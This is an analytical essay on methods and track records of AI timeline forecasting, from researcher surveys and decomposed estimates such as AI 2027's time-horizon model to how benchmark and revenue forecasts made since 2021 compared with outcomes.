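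AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers and always showing how widely people disagree. Showing the spread is clearly right, since even the middle half of respondents' probabilities for the middle of this century ranged from close to zero to more than 50%. Pooling is more doubtful. It stops journalists from picking whichever date makes the better headline, but the pooled date lies between two conflicting answers, and hardly any respondents may believe it.

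Most respondents probably didn't have a date in mind before the survey arrived. They turned a general sense of how fast AI was moving into a number on the spot, and the question's wording strongly influenced that number. The surveys are therefore much better at showing change than at giving a date. When researchers answer the same question with a date thirteen years earlier than in the last round, their opinions have changed. It is much less clear that an answer of "2042" means anything more precise than "probably within a working lifetime".

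### How the survey's milestones turned out

The surveys also asked about particular tasks, and some of those forecasts have come due. In 2016 the researchers' even-odds dates included these four.

| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | No robot came close by then |
| Translate about as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2024 | Language models reached roughly this level on time, for widely spoken languages |
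| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |

This is a better record than the RAND panel's, although the horizons were also shorter. Researchers expected robots' hands to improve faster than they did, and expected writing to take longer than it did. Averaging these errors would make the forecasts look about right and hide this pattern.

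The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Coding agents could do the first and last of these by 2026, on any ordinary reading of the tasks, so the forecast dates for those two look slightly late, if anything.

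The researchers' worst forecasts were about mathematics. According to VentureBeat, the 2023 survey predicted that AI would produce theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years and solve a long-standing problem, "such as a Millennium Prize problem", in 27 years, in 2050. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. A year after that survey, the researchers' median forecast for solving such a problem was later, at about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

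By then the experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042. Their answers put a machine that does every task better than people twelve years before one that solves a famous open problem in mathematics. People solve such problems from time to time, so it would be odd for machines that were better at everything, and cheap enough to run in large numbers, to take so long. The two answers could both be right, since even such a machine might need years to solve a problem that has defeated everyone so far. But the AI experts may also have been forecasting outside their field, since a researcher who works on neural networks has no special knowledge of how hard number theory is.

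The first results came less than two years after the 2024 survey. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The conjecture dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, in higher dimensions. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, but mathematicians have yet to validate the claim.

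The case against the 2054 forecast doesn't depend on the Millennium claim, though Todd includes it. The survey's wording was "long-standing unsolved problems", with the Millennium problems only as an example, and a conjecture that had stood for eighty years seems to qualify. If the wording is read more strictly, to require a problem of Millennium difficulty, the forecast can't be judged against the claim until the claim is validated.

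A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. If respondents had thought a solution equally likely in each year until it came, an even chance by 2054 would have meant about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Events that unlikely do happen, so this one result doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable when the researchers made it. The forecast was still far off, in a field where answers are easier to check than in most others. The same researchers' forecasts about surgery or plumbing could be much more accurate.

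### Where the dates stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good record of forecasting world events. It counts a system as general AI only if the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

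Those dates are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if so. She is then giving only a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, and her unconditional even-odds date is later. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore makes the panel sound more optimistic than it is.

The dates forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and update forecasts, were much earlier as of 26 July 2026. About 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system in October 2032. For the weak version, a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore the rooms of an old Atari game, *Montezuma's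 Revenge*, after limited practice. For the stronger version, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and control a robot body well enough to assemble a model car.

Apart from the model car, these are mostly tests that a system can finish in an afternoon. The institute's panel is forecasting a machine that beats nearly all lawyers, accountants and editors at their jobs, including work that takes months. A person could consistently accept 2032 for the first and 2050 for the second. But the definitions may not explain the whole difference. People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and those who expect general AI soon have more reason to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds a similar split, with prediction markets and models based on computing power giving dates in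 the 2030s, while the 2023 researcher survey gave 2047.

In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, and 22.3% said that general AI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. With so few respondents, these shares could easily be off by several points, and the sample may not be representative of the field.

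Of the same people, 52.4% said that reaching general AI would take a fundamental discovery. Since 66% thought it existed already or would within five years, at least 18% must have believed both. Unless they thought the discovery had already been made, they were predicting when an insight would occur, which Armstrong and Sotala considered much harder than predicting the results of steady work.

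## Whether breaking a forecast into parts makes it more reliable

Survey respondents usually estimate the date of one large event. A forecaster can instead divide the event into parts, estimate each part, and combine the estimates. Cotra did this with her biological anchors, so critics could later identify her estimate for algorithms as the part that had gone wrong. Breaking the forecast into parts made it easier to correct, but not necessarily more accurate to begin with.

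### When experts judge well

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why psychologists disagreed about expert judgment. Researchers who studied decisions mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, where experts have to predict behaviour, and found their judgment poor. Those who studied thinking were impressed by the experts they observed, but mostly in fields like physics, where the subject stays the same while the expert examines it. Shanteau concluded that the findings differed largely because the tasks did.

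Armstrong and Sotala combine his conditions with later work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Experts benefit from repetition, quick feedback, and problems that they can analyse objectively and break into parts. General AI forecasts meet hardly any of these conditions. Armstrong and Sotala think the forecasts clearly meet only one, which is that people expect some errors.

One suggestion is that experts can forecast better by dividing the problem and practising on related tasks that give feedback. For instance, someone who needs the price of computing in 2040 can forecast next year's price with the same method and learn within a year how well it works. But Shanteau's list of task features associated with good expert performance doesn't prove that dividing a problem helps. Problems that divide easily may also be easier in other ways, so an experiment is needed to test whether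 dividing them improves forecasts.

### Estimating the parts of a number

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975) reports an early experiment in which 151 people estimated quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. The group that estimated the parts of each calculation was more accurate overall than the group that guessed each total directly.

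MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, looked for cases where the method fails. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, not the Stuart Armstrong who worked on the database of AI predictions.) They gave ten problems to 280 people and measured each error as a ratio, so an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10, and a perfect answer scores 1. These are seven of the ten problems.

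| Quantity | Typical error, guessed directly | Typical error, built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking the problem down improved estimates of five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. People have little feel for very large numbers. When a misprint in the 1975 paper turned 66.5 million contest entries sent to a Philadelphia radio station into 66.5 billion, other papers repeated the figure and nobody questioned it.

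MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios is more natural and gives a typical gain of about fourfold. By the same method, the error ratio for the small quantities typically grew by a factor of about one and a half.

Decomposition worked badly on the immigration problem because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People typically got one part, the population of the United States, wrong by a factor of two. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied together. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with ten such parts it is more than six times the true value. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor's 2001 review, therefore recommends the method only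 when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the total. Armstrong and Green (2017) report in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that MacGregor summarised three studies and found that decomposition reduced error by an average of 42%. That average includes problems where the method makes estimates worse.

Breaking an estimate into parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed totals directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 11% did. People who estimated parts expected 33% to fall that close, and 9% did. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports a study closer to AI forecasting, in which advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of their estimates, which the students had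 considered nearly impossible. Estimating each subtask separately didn't widen their ranges.

These results give some support to breaking an estimate into parts when the quantity is both enormous and uncertain, like the computing needed to train a general AI. They give less support to doing so when forecasting a date. The experimenters also knew that multiplying their parts together would give the quantity they wanted, whereas nobody has such a formula for general AI.

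### Detailed stories and long lists

People often think a detailed story is more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future with both events includes a suspension. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

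The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, so the story feels more plausible even though each added event makes it less probable. An AI scenario that requires three steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about a 51% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step convincing may well overestimate that chance.

Listing more ways for something to happen also makes people judge it more likely. In a study Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The longer list may remind people of causes they had overlooked, but it also gives them more chances to overestimate.

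*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that someone could make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and overestimating the chance of each. Suppose there are ten separate routes to general AI by some date, each with a real chance of 3%. If a forecaster gives each one 8%, which sounds just as modest, the total comes to 80% instead of at most 30%. The post reports no experiment, and its author has seldom seen anyone add up the chances explicitly. More often, people just say that there are many ways the event could happen.

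### A roadmap for copying a brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. They divided the job into three groups of technologies:

- scanning, which means preserving a brain, slicing it and imaging it finely enough to see the connections between neurons;
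- translation, which means tracing the neurons in those images and working out how each one behaves;
- simulation, which means having enough memory and processing power to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

Researchers can test each technology separately and test the whole method on small animals before trying it on people. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had published its wiring by 1986. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap 22 years later, nobody had a complete working emulation of the worm, so a wiring diagram was not enough. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. That is progress in scanning and tracing, but the wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly each connection acts.

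Emulating a human brain needs about 10^18 operations a second if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, and about 10^22 if the model must include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches. Supercomputers have reached roughly the lower figure, but most of the technology for scanning a brain and translating the scan into a model is still missing.

Armstrong and Sotala think the brain emulation roadmap is one of the few plans with a convincing case that work and money are enough, without a new insight. That seems too generous, because nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation must include, and the computing requirement varies by a factor of 10,000 depending on the answer. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is a difference of about twenty years. The roadmap also covers only one route to general AI. Researchers built today's language models without scanning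 anyone's brain, so slow progress in scanning is weak evidence of when general AI will arrive by other means.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's definition required AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

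| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for the AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Run it for under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Greatly expand the supply of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
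| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Removing the five possible disruptions raises the forecast from 0.4% to only 1.1%. Raising the third step from 16% to 60% instead gives 1.5%. Changing every step has a much larger effect. If each step's chance of failure is half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, the forecast rises to 12%.

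Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that an overall probability above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, so their claim depends on whether 80% is unreasonably high for each step once all the earlier ones have succeeded.

A critic named Paul raised several objections in the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. The most important was that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If the algorithms turn out ten times more efficient than expected, the chips can be ten times more expensive. Suppose there are five such factors, and each is equally likely to be twice as good as needed or half as good. The chance that all five turn out well is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if they can offset each other, three good results are enough, and the chance of getting at least three is 50%.

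One author replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which already allow for success at one step making the next easier. This answers a different objection, because multiplying conditional probabilities gives the chance that all ten things happen, which equals the chance of general AI only if all ten are necessary.

Paul also couldn't tell what some of the numbers meant. The author explained that the first step required algorithms that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". But learning speed is also the second step and cost is the third, so the list may count the same difficulty twice. Paul made a similar complaint about war, which he saw as another reason for delay rather than a separate step. The author replied that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay AI past 2043, and that most wars wouldn't delay it that long.

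The authors' case was stronger on robots. Paul thought that sufficiently good AI could manage with existing robot bodies. One author pointed out that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them, which suggests that the bodies themselves aren't good enough.

Both sides agreed that they differed most over how much AI would speed up AI research. A large speedup would make several of the later steps easier at once. The speedup is not one of the ten steps, so a reader has to work out how much of it is already included in the other estimates.

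### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had criticised this style of argument years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

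Yudkowsky blamed three errors. Forecasters don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. Forecasters also treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. And they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so adding stages lowers the combined probability too much. If ten steps each have a real chance of 98%, the combined chance is 82%, but a forecaster who gives each one 90% gets 35%.

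Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges that Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance at the outset. If his estimates for the first four stages were right and the markets were right about the last two, the original chance would have been 4.6%, about three times his figure but still small.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and the three errors Yudkowsky identified are all avoidable. Yudkowsky, who wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning, therefore goes too far in not recommending it. A forecaster can check whether each stage is necessary, describe the world in which the earlier stages have succeeded before estimating the next, and use a probability as high as 98% when she believes it. She can also break the problem down in a second way and compare the answers, as MacGregor's 2001 review suggests. The ten-step forecast would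 be more convincing if a different breakdown had also produced a figure near 0.4%.

The same ten steps can make general AI seem almost inevitable when told as a story and almost impossible when their probabilities are multiplied in a table, so people who tell scenarios tend to overestimate its chances and people who multiply stages tend to underestimate them.

### Extending METR's time horizon

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a quantitative model of when AI would automate coding. The model relied heavily on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

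METR gives AI models a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people doing the same work. A model nearly always completes tasks that take a person a minute and usually fails at tasks that take days. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The model may finish a task much sooner than a person would, and its horizon doesn't measure how long it can run unattended.

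In METR's original study, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. One version of the *AI 2027* model extended that trend in four steps.

1. Take the current horizon.
2. Choose the horizon that a "superhuman coder" would need, meaning an AI that does everything a leading company's best programmers do, but faster and more cheaply.
3. Estimate how long each doubling will take, and whether doublings will get quicker.
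4. Adjust for AI speeding up AI research, and for companies having better models internally than the ones they release.

The forecasters gave ranges instead of single values and ran the calculation many times to get a probability for each year. A second version started from the date when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of research-engineering tasks. It then added time for the remaining gaps, such as handling larger software projects and working without quick feedback.

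In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. It concentrated on the third step, where the forecasters gave a lot of weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years wherever it starts. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

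| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At a steady 5 months each | With each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 17 | 85 months | 42 months |
| 1 second | 23 | 115 months | 46 months |

An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would need five years longer than one that could manage hour-long tasks if the doublings came at a steady pace, but only one year longer if the doublings sped up. titotal argued that the model's dates depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on what AI could currently do. He also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that parts of the published code didn't match the written description.

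Eli Lifland, who had led the work on the model, acknowledged and corrected some of these errors, but he defended the quickening curve. He argued that going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. He also argued that if a machine is ever built that can do any task a person can, however long, it will have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point before then. This is a good reason to expect the doublings to quicken eventually, but it doesn't establish when they will start to or that 10% is the right rate.

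The project replaced the model at the end of 2025. In the new model, the full automation of coding came about three years later than in the old one, mainly because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, writing for the project, put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. On its own, this faster rate brings the dates forward again, because eleven doublings would take about 47 months instead of the 77 months they take at the old rate of seven months each.

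These revisions are the best argument for publishing a breakdown. An outsider could find a questionable assumption within weeks, and the forecasters could change it. Nobody could have done that with Shane Legg's prediction of 2028 or a survey answer of 2042. But the simulations also made the forecast look more scientific than it was, because their results depended heavily on a curve the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

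Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not fully predict how well AI does real work, because METR's tasks need a clear result that a computer can score, and much real work doesn't have one. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. He reports that AI at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. His equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the same models' horizons would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI on METR's benchmark.

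Part of that difference was known. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier work. The benchmark figures in this comparison are also estimates based on the models' general capability scores, not direct measurements.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the predicted date by five doublings, or less than two years at the 2026 rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the ability to do real research work is improving more slowly than the benchmark suggests, and the model is extending the wrong trend.

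### Progress already made, and the missing part

The economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid these problems by asking AI specialists about the past. He asked people who had worked in one subfield for about twenty years how far it had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%, and most hadn't noticed any acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

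This method has an advantage under Shanteau's conditions, because a specialist in machine translation has seen twenty years of results in the field, and another specialist can dispute the answer today. But "10% of the way" has no clear unit, and the step from past progress to a date is still a forecast. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance and advances half a percentage point a year. At a constant pace, it needs another 180 years. If the pace doubles every five years, it needs about 24. When Hanson collected his answers, neural networks were only beginning to take over many of these subfields. Machine translation improved much faster once it adopted them.

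Hanson's question also depends on someone having named all the subfields. If the list is incomplete, a forecast built from it leaves out some of the work. The seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal, for instance, didn't include common-sense knowledge, which Lenat later set out to write down in Cyc. A breakdown of finished work doesn't have this weakness, since whether HARPY met its error target doesn't depend on what else speech recognition turned out to require.

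People are bad at noticing what a breakdown leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". Others saw a version without several major causes, including the ignition system, and put only 14% there when they should have put about 47%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

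The *AI 2027* forecasters added time for gaps they hadn't named. That is better than assuming the list is complete, but they could only guess how much to add. The people in the car experiment had all seen cars that wouldn't start, and they still allowed less than a third of what they should have for causes missing from the list.

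## How forecasts made since 2021 have turned out

Since 2021 forecasters have made many numerical predictions about AI with deadlines, and enough of the deadlines have passed to show where they went wrong. AI test scores mostly rose faster than forecasters expected. Other forecasts erred in both directions. AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone predicted, but public concern about AI grew more slowly.

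### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of how well the best AI would do on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the top score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's group had built one of the benchmarks, MATH, from high-school mathematics contests. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best program at the time scored 7%. Another benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

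| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges they were 90% sure of, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside them. The journalist Kelsey Piper notes in a 2023 blog post, drafted with Ajeya Cotra, that the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any program would score above 20% on MATH.

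The MATH forecast was too low partly because of unlucky timing. Google published Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too optimistic. Still, a good forecast would have allowed for a sudden jump, because few people had yet tried to do well on MATH. Unlucky timing also doesn't explain the forecasters' error on MMLU.

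Steinhardt's group had expected slow progress too. When they released the MATH benchmark, they wrote that substantial gains would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". They were partly right, since Google trained Minerva on a large amount of extra mathematical text instead of just making it bigger.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and these were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He still got some of the reasons wrong. For example, he forgot that bigger models would also learn from more data.

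The MATH question's rules didn't allow calculators, and the best score under them in June 2023 was 69.6%. Within weeks, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. A forecast of 84% for "AI on MATH" that didn't mention calculators could therefore have been judged either about right or 14 points too high.

### Errors that cancel out

Metaculus ran a larger contest, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though this could have been due to chance.

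Forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on tests overestimated progress on other questions, but some of those had little to do with AI. One group was about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was about the number of papers published over periods of about six months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts weren't very informative either. Prieto used a score that is zero for a forecaster who treats every possible answer as equally likely, and higher for one who gives more probability to the true answer. The Metaculus forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts Prieto scored got zero or less.

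### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 to answer 172 forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

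By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a program can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
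| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists had thought each of the four results two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Multiplying those ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so the specialists' real advantage is much smaller. The results surprised both groups, since even the specialists had given them an average chance of about one in four.

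Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The rules would have been less useful for MATH, where scores hardly rose at first and then jumped to 50%.

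Both groups also expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper objected in 2023 that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted the same year that some group would spend that much on a single model within twelve months. The report later graded its prediction as too early, but a group has since spent that much. The tournament's forecast for 2030 is therefore already several times too low.

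The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. The specialists' better record on MATH is therefore little reason to prefer their views about the end of the century.

### A crowd that expected fast progress

In a survey by the AI Digest project, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. They were mostly fairly junior people in the field who had heard about the survey on social media or through a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the conference researchers who gave 2042. In early 2026, the research institute Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

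| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

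This is a much better record than Hypermind's, with two forecasts almost exactly right. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publicising high scores on Cybench, since the scores would make their models look dangerous. The only overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on that benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the forecasters had expected from a single model.

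The group's accuracy does not seem to come from its belief in fast progress, since members who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did at least as well as those who expected it sooner. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that general AI is decades away, because high scores may not translate into general ability.

The same people's revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar measure) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying their expected growth rate to the correct figure gives $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than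 half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than they expected, almost fivefold in a year.

The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during the year, which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

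### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started its standing panel, LEAP, in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a panel member who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, compared some of the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what had happened so far.

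| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
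| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so most of the others' forecasts were even further off. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

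The FrontierMath forecast is hard to excuse as bad luck. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, even though the AI Digest's forecasters, with less evidence, had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether that would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although on many benchmarks going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score double from 2% to 4% in six months and expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another eighteen months, but the score will reach 32% if it keeps doubling.

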